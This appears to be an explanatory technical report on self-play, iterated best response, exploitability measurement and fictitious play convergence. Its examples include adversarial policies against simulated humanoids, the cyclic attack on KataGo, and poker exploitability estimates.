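# Self-play and iterated best response for finding weaknesses in learned policies, and when they settle on exploitable ones

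## Policies, opponents and how exploitability is measured

Self-play and iterated best response train a decision-making program against an opponent that also learns. Researchers have used them to build strong players of Go, chess and poker. They also use them to find weaknesses, by training a second program to beat the first, examining how it wins, then training the loser against the winner and repeating the process. Game theory defines when this process has finished and provides a measure of how far from that point it stopped.

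The methods in this report test a policy, which is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The rule is now usually a neural network. A walking robot's policy takes in joint angles and velocities and outputs joint forces. A poker policy takes in its own cards and the betting so far. Most such policies are trained by reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a cycle in which an agent observes a state, acts and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward.

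The defender, also called the "victim" or "protagonist", is the policy that researchers want to test or harden. The attacker, or "adversary", is the policy they train to make the defender fail.

### Zero-sum games and why an equilibrium is safe

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff describes the outcome for both. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens with a betting game in which Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. If Chooser always picks the same hand, Hider can use the other and she gets nothing. She can do better with a mixed strategy, which selects actions at random with set probabilities. If she picks left with probability 2/3, she expects 2/3 of a coin whether Hider uses his left hand (2/3 × 1) or his right (1/3 × 2). Hider can likewise limit his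 expected loss to 2/3 of a coin, whatever she does, by using his left hand with probability 2/3.

So Chooser can guarantee 2/3, and Hider can stop her getting more. This is the value of the game, also called the minimax value. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has one, provided the players may randomise. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, as long as the individual draw stays secret.

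A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a given, fixed opponent. Against a Hider who always uses his right hand, the best response is to pick the right hand every time. A best response never needs to randomise, since an average of payoffs cannot exceed the largest of them. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that at least one exists in any finite game, with any number of players.

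In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium is stable and also protects each player against every possible opponent. Let x\* be the defender's strategy in the equilibrium and y\* the attacker's. By definition, y\* is a best response to x\*, and it holds the defender to exactly the value of the game. Every other attacker, including ones nobody has thought of yet, therefore does the same or worse against x\*. If the two roles are symmetric, as in rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0 and no opponent can beat x\* on average. This protection does not depend on keeping the attacker that x\* was trained with. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) points out that a defender from one equilibrium of these games and an attacker from another also form an equilibrium. That can fail outside zero-sum games, where, as Nash had already remarked, different equilibria may give the players different payoffs.

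The theorem covers finite games, but a robot's controller chooses from a continuous range of forces. An exercise in the published edition of *Game Theory, Alive* describes a game in which two players each name a number from 0 to 1 and the higher number wins a dollar, except that exactly 1 loses to any lower number. This game has no equilibrium. The theorem also holds if the payoff varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of actions, a condition that many control problems meet at least roughly.

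### The duality gap and exploitability

Write u(x, y) for player one's average payoff when player one uses policy x and player two uses policy y. If player one could study y and switch to a best response, the payoff would rise to the maximum of u(x′, y) over all policies x′. If player two could study x and switch, it would fall to the minimum of u(x, y′) over all y′. The duality gap is the distance between those two numbers:

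duality gap(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

exploitability(x, y) = duality gap(x, y) / 2

Adding and subtracting the value V splits the gap into two parts. The maximum minus V is how much player two's policy loses to a best response, relative to V, and V minus the minimum is the same quantity for player one's policy. Neither part can be negative, so the gap is zero only when both policies guarantee the value, which makes them a Nash equilibrium. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) interpret half the gap as the average payoff of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat.

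*Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the whole sum instead of half of it, and the poker literature calls that sum NashConv. The same pair of policies can therefore have an exploitability of 0.2 in one paper and 0.4 in another. For a single policy, the natural measure is its own part of the sum, which is the value of the game minus the policy's worst-case payoff.

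For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 and a loss −1.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The best response is to play paper every time, which makes the rock-lover lose 1/4 per game on average. Since the game's value is 0, the exploitability of the rock-lover's strategy is 1/4. If both players use this strategy, each could gain 1/4 by switching to paper, so the total gap is 1/2, and half of that is again 1/4. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

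The flaw is hard to notice because the mixture breaks even against a copy of itself and against the equilibrium player, who throws each hand a third of the time and breaks even against everybody. Only an opponent who looks for the weakness will win the quarter point. That opponent does not have to be good at the game. It always throws paper, so it would lose every game to a player who always throws scissors.

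In a larger example, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an ordinary reinforcement learner on Leduc, a miniature version of poker, and played it against a policy close to equilibrium. The near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 per game, less than a third of the roughly 2.39 that a true best response would have won, averaged over the two seats. The match against a strong opponent therefore missed most of the learner's exploitability, which was slightly higher than that of a player who acts at random (2.37).

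### Estimating exploitability when the game is too big

Computing an exact best response means working through the whole game. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10^14 decision points, and out of reach for the no-limit version, which has around 10^160. For five smaller games, each with millions of distinguishable situations, Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes exact exploitability in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. These games include versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

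For larger games, researchers train an attacker and measure how much it wins. Once one player's policy is fixed, that player becomes part of the environment, and the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a mediocre attacker wins less than the best possible one would. In small games where Timbers and colleagues could compute the exact value, their neural-network attacker recovered between 86% and 97% of it. In a much larger poker game, it recovered only 69% against a policy that always calls, which is a very simple target.

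Researchers can tighten the bound in different ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers by different methods and keeps the best result. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, first tests its attacker on games with known answers. Even so, it interprets a reading of 0.000 on its large auction only as exploitability below the smallest amount the method can resolve, and it does not claim that its lower bound certifies an equilibrium. That seems the right way to read any such zero. Measuring exploitability can also take longer than training. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), a training run on the sequential games took under 4 hours, while the exploitability estimate took up to 12.

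Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong policies from weak ones in games like chess. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This matters for safety tests because it helps indicate whether anyone will find the weakness.

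### Turning a controller test into a game

A robot crossing a room has no opponent, so testers have to supply one. They treat the controller as the defender and give an attacker a specified means of interfering. The attacker's reward is the negative of the controller's, which makes the test a zero-sum game.

The attacker's powers differ between papers. In one of the simulations in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), the attacker applies a force to the foot of a one-legged hopping robot. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker controls a second simulated robot in the same arena as the defender, and can change the defender's observations only by moving that robot.

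The attacker can also falsify the agent's sensor readings. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker replace the reading of the true state s with any reading from an allowed set B(s), without changing the state itself. Their smallest example is a grid with a target and some traps. The agent uses an exact table of the right moves instead of a neural network, and it reaches the target easily when the readings are correct. An attacker that can misreport the agent's position by one cell can repeatedly steer it into a trap. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) sets up this kind of contest on a simulated wind farm with two turbines.

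All of these games need a limit on the attacker. Pinto and colleagues set a maximum force, and note that an unreasonably strong attacker can always stop the controller from completing its task, while one with zero strength reduces the game to ordinary training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) notes that the problem can become trivial without a bound on sensor errors. The limit also affects learning. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong leave the controller with nothing to learn from, and attacks that are too weak do not make it robust.

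The limit on the attacker is part of the game's rules, so any safety claim based on the game holds only within that limit. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) assumes that the attacker can move an observation by at most a distance ε and that the learner knows ε or an upper bound on it during training. Its threat model excludes larger alterations that change what an image depicts. A controller that withstands every sensor error up to 5% may still fail at 6% or in a gust of wind.

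Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, the two roles here are not symmetric, so the value need not be 0, and usually nobody knows what it is. Testers can report the controller's reward against the strongest attacker they found. If that reward is low, the controller may be poor, or the limit may permit attacks that no controller could withstand.

### Four training loops, and what a weak result means

The simplest method is to freeze the defender and train an attacker against it. In iterated best response, the two sides take turns training, each against the other's most recent policy. Each side can also train against a mixture of its opponent's past policies. In fictitious play this mixture is their plain average, and in double oracle it comes from solving the game among the policies collected so far. In simultaneous self-play, both sides update at once, either as two separate networks or as one network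 playing against copies of itself.

If any of these loops reached an equilibrium of the full game, a new attacker trained against the frozen defender could not push the defender's expected payoff below the game's value. Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against self-play policies for simulated humanoids, and the attackers reliably beat most of them by exploiting their weaknesses. Training that produces such an exploitable policy has either not converged or has converged to something other than an equilibrium of the full game.

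*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) distinguishes exploitability against the strategies that training has discovered so far from exploitability in the full game, which equals the first quantity plus whatever the best undiscovered strategies would add. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players have discovered only rock and paper, and both settle on paper. Neither can gain by switching to rock, so their exploitability against the discovered strategies is zero and training has nothing left to change. They are still exploitable in the full game, because an opponent who plays scissors beats them every time.

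## Training an attacker against a frozen policy

The four training loops differ in which opponents each side learns from, but they share one step. A researcher freezes the defender so that it stops learning, then trains an attacker against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Doing this once tests the defender, while repeating it and letting the defender learn from each attack trains it. Experiments on simulated robots, poker and Go published between 2019 and 2023 showed how effectively the test exposes weaknesses. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have used it mostly to evaluate new training methods.

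### How a game becomes a one-player problem

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on the current state s, the attacker's action a and the defender's action b. Once the defender's policy π is fixed, b is a random draw with fixed probabilities in each state, much like a roll of dice. Gleave and colleagues therefore fold the defender into the rules of the game:

next state drawn from T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

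When the defender's policy π is frozen, the attacker faces a one-player environment whose rules are unknown but fixed. An optimal policy in that environment is a best response to π. If the defender kept learning, the rules would change while the attacker was learning them. Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed target is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

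The attacker must be able to play the defender many times. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker only this "black-box" access, without the defender's weights or internal activations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) allowed "gray-box" access, in which the attacker can also run the defender's network on any position, as anyone with a working copy of the program can. The method of Timbers and colleagues uses the defender's action probabilities, but a tester who sees only the actions can estimate these by querying the defender repeatedly or training an imitator. A poor imitation weakens the attack but does not invalidate its result.

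The attacker's reward is usually just the result of the game. Gleave and colleagues gave a reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie. This reward does not favour good play in the ordinary sense, and the attackers often play very badly. Besides a win rate, the tester gets recordings of the defender failing, which are useful for debugging, and a learning curve that shows how hard the weakness was to find.

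### Simulated humanoids that lose to an opponent on the floor

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that another team had trained for contests between simulated robots. These policies had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

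In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that had trained with the runner won 47% of games, while an attacker trained against the frozen runner won 86%. The attacker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the attacking goalkeeper also never stood up. In sumo, where falling over loses the bout, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One defender fell over in 88% of bouts as it tried to tackle the kneeling attacker. Against two other sumo defenders, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did.

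Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse these policies, using one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won 30% to 50% of the shootouts, but the goalkeeper generally wins those if the kicker misses.

To find out how the attack worked, the team hid the attacker from the runner by replacing the runner's observation of its opponent's position with a constant, a typical starting position. They then replayed the games against the same opponents.

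| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent hidden | 78% | 1% at most |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner's observations hurts the runner, as one would expect, but hiding the attacker makes the runner almost unbeatable. The attacker must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed of it, not by getting in the way. This also shows that the runner used its observations poorly, because a runner that used them well would never do better with less information.

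The attack did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a defender is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its input. The defender receives 24 numbers for the opponent's joint positions in the humanoid games, but only 15 in the four-legged one. Two body shapes are weak evidence for this explanation, particularly since a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over.

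### Checking a learned attacker against exact answers

For card and board games, Timbers and colleagues built an attacker that combines a neural network with search. In poker, it works out how likely the defender is to hold each possible hand, given how the frozen policy would have bet with that hand. It then samples a hand from those probabilities and explores a possible continuation, with the frozen policy choosing the defender's moves. After many such samples, it picks an action, and the network learns from the search results.

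The version published in 2022 did well where exact answers were available. In limit Texas hold'em, it recovered 97% of the exact value against a policy that always calls and 90% against a player who acts at random. Local best response, an older poker method that judges positions by a hand-written rule, recovered about 65% against the random player. The attacker also faced more sensible defenders, made by running an equilibrium solver for only ten rounds. In small versions of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, and Scotland Yard, a board game of pursuit, it recovered between 94.9% and 99.9%.

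The learning curves showed a difference between policies that the final scores did not. In Leduc poker, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1 and a policy from seven rounds of the solver has 1.01, but the attacker took noticeably longer to learn to beat the solver's policy.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Like other modern Go programs, KataGo learned by self-play and looks ahead by searching a tree of possible moves. Each step of the search is a "visit", and more visits per move generally make the program stronger.

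The team replaced self-play with victim-play, in which the attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy. An attacker that did this would constantly mispredict KataGo's moves, so the team changed its search to draw a move from KataGo's network wherever KataGo would move in the tree. This models KataGo as if it did not look ahead. A more faithful variant runs KataGo's own search at each of those points, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

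An attacker that starts from random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, which leaves it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues first trained their attacker against early saved versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Later they raised the threshold to 75% and increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits.

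Their first attacker found a cheap trick. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game at a moment when the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training on 0.13% of KataGo's own computing budget. The team then wrote a rule into KataGo that forbids such passes, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. A new attacker, trained against the patched version, found a different weakness, which also worked on the original program:

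| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, a move can take more than an hour on a high-end home computer. The attacker used 600 visits throughout, and giving it more visits did not help.

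The method is called the cyclic attack. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker starts by placing a small group in one quarter of the board, where it looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then gradually places stones around the outside of the ring until no empty points remain next to it, which captures the whole ring.

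In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, the attacker began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply just one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs misjudge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are very rare in normal play. Wu's team has since trained KataGo on such positions, with only partial success.

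The attacker's result depends almost entirely on whether it captures the ring. On a board of 361 points, the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, include a 167.5-point win over KataGo at ten million visits and a 282.5-point loss to it.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's. People can use the method more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a KataGo program that someone else ran. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra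 stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and over more than 2,300 public games on KGS it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Wang and colleagues treat these losses as part of the evidence. The attacker loses to amateurs yet beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go. A win through better play would have revealed little about KataGo's weaknesses.

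### Why success proves more than failure

A best response does at least as well against the defender as any attacker that a researcher manages to train. For a frozen defender x and any attacker a, this gives

exploitability of x ≥ (average payoff of a against x) − V

where V is the value of the game to the attacker. In Go without draws, a player who takes each colour equally often has a value of 50% of games. On that basis, a win rate of 97.3% puts KataGo's exploitability at 47.3 percentage points or more, out of a possible 50. It makes no difference how the attacker was found or how badly it plays against everyone else. The only uncertainty is in the measurement. The 72% against the ten-million-visit KataGo comes from 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 points either way.

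In You Shall Not Pass the roles are unequal and nobody knows the game's value, so the attacker's 86% win rate alone does not measure how exploitable the runner is. It does show that self-play had not reached an equilibrium, because the runner's training partner won only 47% and could have won 86% by switching to the attacker's policy. The duality gap of the pair was therefore at least 39 points. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same test on policies from several two-player training methods, including ones that train against whole populations of opponents. An attacker trained until it stopped improving beat every policy more than half the time, and *Reinforcement Learning* concludes that none was even close to an equilibrium. In an even contest, a win rate above one half rules out an exact equilibrium, but whether a policy is close to one depends on how far above one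 half the win rate is.

A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with one training budget, did not find a weakness. In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained attackers directly against two programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system, and these attackers won about 20% and 40% of games. The win rate rose to around 90% when they trained against a defender that searched very little at first and then searched more in stages. Wang and colleagues give the final figures as 90% against the program without search and 65% at its full search setting. Even 65% is well above the win rates from direct training, and only the attacker's training had changed.

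Earlier researchers used local best response to test Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em poker. With a choice of 56 bet sizes, the method won 763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. When they restricted it to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds, it won 3,763. A player who folds every hand loses 750, so Slumbot appears about as exploitable as that player by the first result and five times as exploitable by the second. The more general attacker of Timbers and colleagues won 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot, far less than 3,763, so even a well-validated method can miss most of a weakness.

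The same doubt applies when an attacker's winnings shrink as the defender trains. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training attackers against saved versions of it. The attackers won about 1.0 per round against the version saved after 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against much later versions. Solly probably improved, but a fixed attack method also finds less as weaknesses get harder to learn, and these results cannot separate the two effects. Some of the tests had one attacker facing two copies of Solly. With three players, an equilibrium no longer guarantees a player any fixed value, so the attacker's score in those tests is not exploitability in the strict sense.

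### Reporting how hard the attacker tried

Measured exploitability depends on the search for an attacker, so a report of low exploitability needs to describe that search in enough detail for someone to repeat it. Holeček and Lisý (2026) do this well for *NashDreamer*, a method that trains policies partly inside a learned simulation of the game. For two games too large to calculate exploitability exactly, they freeze each policy and train ten attackers from each seat, with different random seeds, for 3,000 steps. They play 100,000 games with every attacker, keep the best result for each seat and add the two. They describe the sum as a lower bound, comparable only with results at the same budget.

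They also check for attackers that clearly haven't trained enough. The defender's own partner is one possible opponent, so a best response must score at least as well as that partner does. If an attacker scores lower, its low score isn't evidence that the defender is safe. None of their main results failed this check. Averaging over the ten attackers instead of taking the best made their strongest method on 13-card Goofspiel look nearly twice as safe (0.093 instead of 0.168), and two of its ten training runs then failed the check.

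Several kinds of attacker are better than one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* reports that its three attackers had stopped improving, with changes below 1% over the last 50 rounds of training, and that the two weaker ones recovered at least 94% of what the strongest did. This suggests that the training went well, although all three could still have missed the same weakness. The attacker's design also matters. Testing a policy against a perfect player is not enough, even in Connect Four, where perfect play is known. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) explains that a policy trained on recorded games may be easiest to beat by first steering it into unfamiliar positions, where it makes mistakes, and only then playing the winning moves. The paper builds an attacker that does this.

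A report on an attack should give the attacker's training compute both as an absolute amount and as a share of the defender's. Wang and colleagues report 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor for the cyclic attacker and at least 15,881 for KataGo, so the attack used about 14% as much compute. Measured in games, the share would be under 2%, because the later games were against a KataGo that searched heavily, and each took a lot of compute. They also report results for smaller amounts of training against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The attacker won 64.6% of games after using 4.7% of KataGo's training compute, 94% after 7.6% and 95.7% after the full 14%. From a curve like this, readers can estimate roughly how much compute someone else would need to find the weakness, and see whether the attack was still improving when training stopped. The report should also give the search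 each side used during the test games, since changing that setting alone reduced KataGo's losses from 100% to 72%.

Ordinary matches take less compute than training an attacker, but they can miss weaknesses that a trained attacker exploits. On 13-card Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý found no difference in head-to-head win rate between their method and the same learning algorithm without the simulation, but trained attackers won about twice as much from the policies trained without it.

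## Best responses to the latest opponent and to the average of past ones

In iterated best response, the attacker and defender take turns finding a best response to the other's frozen policy. In rock-paper-scissors, this process cycles. If the defender always plays rock, the attacker's best response is always to play paper. The defender then switches to scissors, the attacker to rock, the defender to paper and the attacker to scissors, which makes rock the defender's best response again.

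Each policy in the cycle only ever throws one hand, which makes it maximally exploitable. Training still looks like steady success, because each new policy beats the one it trained against in every game. More computing power would not help, since each best response is already exact.

The average policy over the cycle plays each hand a third of the time, which happens to be the equilibrium. But running the cycle and averaging the policies afterwards does not find the equilibrium in every game. One counterexample is a game that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* uses to rule out a similar shortcut. One player has a fourth action, SafeRock, which wins 0.99 against scissors and draws with rock and paper. Ordinary rock wins 1 against scissors, so SafeRock is never the best response to any single action, and iterated best response never plays it. Yet in equilibrium that player uses SafeRock about half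 the time. Averaging cannot add an action that was never played in training, so the learners have to face mixtures while they train.

### Fictitious play, round by round

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way to compute equilibria. Each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far:

1. Both players start with any action.
2. Each player counts how often the opponent has played each action.
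3. Each player picks the action that would earn the most against that mixture, using some rule to break ties.
4. Both players add the new actions to the record and return to step 2.

The method outputs the average of each player's actions over all rounds. An easy way to run it is to keep a score for each action, equal to the total that action would have earned against the opponent's past moves, and to play the highest-scoring action next.

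In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Yuanhao Wang (2025) works out the exact sequence of moves for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The players make the same move as each other in every round, and the duality gap of their averages is twice the top score divided by the number of rounds.

| Round | Both play | Rock's score | Paper's score | Scissors' score | Duality gap of the averages |
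|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0.44 |

The gap does not shrink every round. After round 3, paper and scissors are tied as best responses, and the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, which widens the gap. After nine rounds the average is 1/9 rock, 3/9 paper and 5/9 scissors. An opponent who always plays rock wins 2/9 per game against that mixture, which is half the gap.

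The next runs are seven rocks, nine papers and eleven scissors. While both players use an action, its score doesn't change, because it draws with itself. The action that will replace it starts further behind each time, so the runs keep getting longer, while the top score rises by only 2 for every three runs. After 9k² rounds the top score is 2k and the duality gap is 4/(9k). The gap is 0.044 after 900 rounds and 0.0044 after 90,000, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds.

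### What Robinson proved

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that under fictitious play in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of both players' average strategies goes to zero, whatever actions the players start with and however they break ties.

The guarantee covers the average policy, not the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest policy always plays a single hand, so its exploitability is still 1 at round 90,000. If a developer trains this way and deploys the final network, the theorem does not limit how exploitable that network is. To deploy the average, the developer can keep all the past policies, pick one at random before each game and use it for the whole game.

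Even the average may never settle on one policy. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games in which a player has a range of equilibrium policies. In one example, player one chooses between two actions, and player two has an action that pays player one 1/4 whichever she picks. Any mixture that gives each of player one's actions a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is then an equilibrium policy for her. Moon proves that in games of this kind, if the player starts with no history, the average approaches the equilibrium range but never converges to a single point, whatever the tie-breaking rule. A policy that keeps changing is therefore not evidence that training has failed, and testers need to measure exploitability itself.

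Robinson's proof is by induction on the number of actions. Multiply the duality gap by the number of rounds to get a running total. The gap goes to zero if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Now cut the history into long blocks of equal length, which can be of two kinds:

- In some blocks, at least one action is never a best response. The players are in effect playing a smaller game without that action. The induction has already dealt with smaller games, so the total rises only slightly.
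- In the other blocks, every action is a best response at some moment. Scores can change only by a limited amount per round, so by the end of the block each player's scores are close together. No action then earns much more than the others, and the total cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the block length, however many rounds came before.

The total never exceeds that fixed amount plus the small increases since the last block of the second kind. Dividing the total by the number of rounds brings the gap arbitrarily close to zero.

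The same argument gives a speed, which Robinson did not state and which later authors credit to her and to Shapiro (1958). Each action added to the game multiplies the number of rounds needed by a factor inversely proportional to the target gap. For a game with m actions on one side and n on the other, the gap after t rounds is at most of order

t^(−1/(m+n−2))

This guarantee is very weak. When each player has ten actions, the exponent is 1/18, so halving the bound takes 2^18 (about 262,000) times as many rounds.

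### Karlin's conjecture and the games that break it

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. There was good reason to believe this, since related learning methods achieve that rate and fictitious play repeatedly matched it in simulations.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found an exception in a game where both players name a number from 1 to n and the first player wins a point if the numbers match. If an adversary chooses how to break every tie, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). They build this case by placing a slow sequence of plays for two numbers inside the three-number game, placing the result inside the four-number game, and so on.

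This result depends on an adversary breaking the ties. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) showed that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in the same game when each player breaks ties in a fixed order. That left open a weaker form of the conjecture, in which the tie-breaking rule is fixed or ties do not occur.

Wang disproved the weaker form in 2025 with a game, with ten actions per player, in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/3). The game has no ties after the first move, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence. Then, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed how to construct, for every whole number k from 2 up, a game with rate t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first move. They developed the construction with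 help from ChatGPT and Gemini and verified it in the proof checker Lean. Their result means that no single exponent, however small, holds for all games.

Both constructions build on rock-paper-scissors. The gap is proportional to the top score divided by the number of rounds, so it closes slowly when the top score keeps climbing quickly. In plain rock-paper-scissors, the top score climbs ever more slowly because the runs get longer. Wang links three copies of the game so that play stays in one copy for a while, then moves to the next. While play is elsewhere, the scores in the first copy shift relative to each other until they match an earlier stage, when runs were shorter and the top score climbed faster. The q-th visit lasts about q² rounds and raises the top score by about q. After q visits, roughly q³ rounds have passed and the top score is roughly q², so the gap is about 1/q, or t^(−1/3)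 after t rounds.

Abernethy and colleagues keep only one copy of the inner game and add actions that reset it. In the first step of their construction, the inner game is rock-paper-scissors, and on visit q it runs from stage q to stage 2q. An "endpoint" action then becomes the best response and starts the reset. One group of reset actions lowers the old scores, and a second group raises them again into the pattern of stage q+1, but at a higher overall level. The enlarged game is regular enough to replace rock-paper-scissors in a still larger game, which has rate t^(−1/4), and the step can repeat indefinitely. With a single inner copy, each player has only (k+1)² − 5 actions.

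At rate t^(−1/k), halving the gap takes 2^k times as many rounds:

| Rate | Actions per player in the 2026 games | Rounds needed to halve the gap | Rounds needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | 4 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| t^(−1/3) | 11 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| t^(−1/4) | 20 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| t^(−1/8) | 76 | 256 times | 100 million times |

A round takes microseconds for a small table of payoffs, but for a neural network it can be a full training run. The cyclic attack on KataGo, in effect one approximate best response, took years of GPU time. When each round needs that much computation, even a convergence rate of t^(−1/2), at which halving the error takes four times as many rounds, becomes impractical after a few halvings.

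Mathematicians have proved a rate of t^(−1/2) for only a few families of games. Robinson's argument gives it for two-action games, and it also holds for games whose payoffs are zero except for positive entries on the diagonal, if ties are broken in a fixed order. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves it for a generalised, weighted form of rock-paper-scissors, if both players start the same way and break ties the same way. Daskalakis and Pan also saw about t^(−1/2) when they simulated games with random payoffs, and the games with slower rates are carefully engineered. A contest between two robots is neither random nor engineered to be slow, so neither kind of evidence predicts its rate. It seems sensible to plan for t^(−1/2) and measure the actual rate.

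### Faster variants

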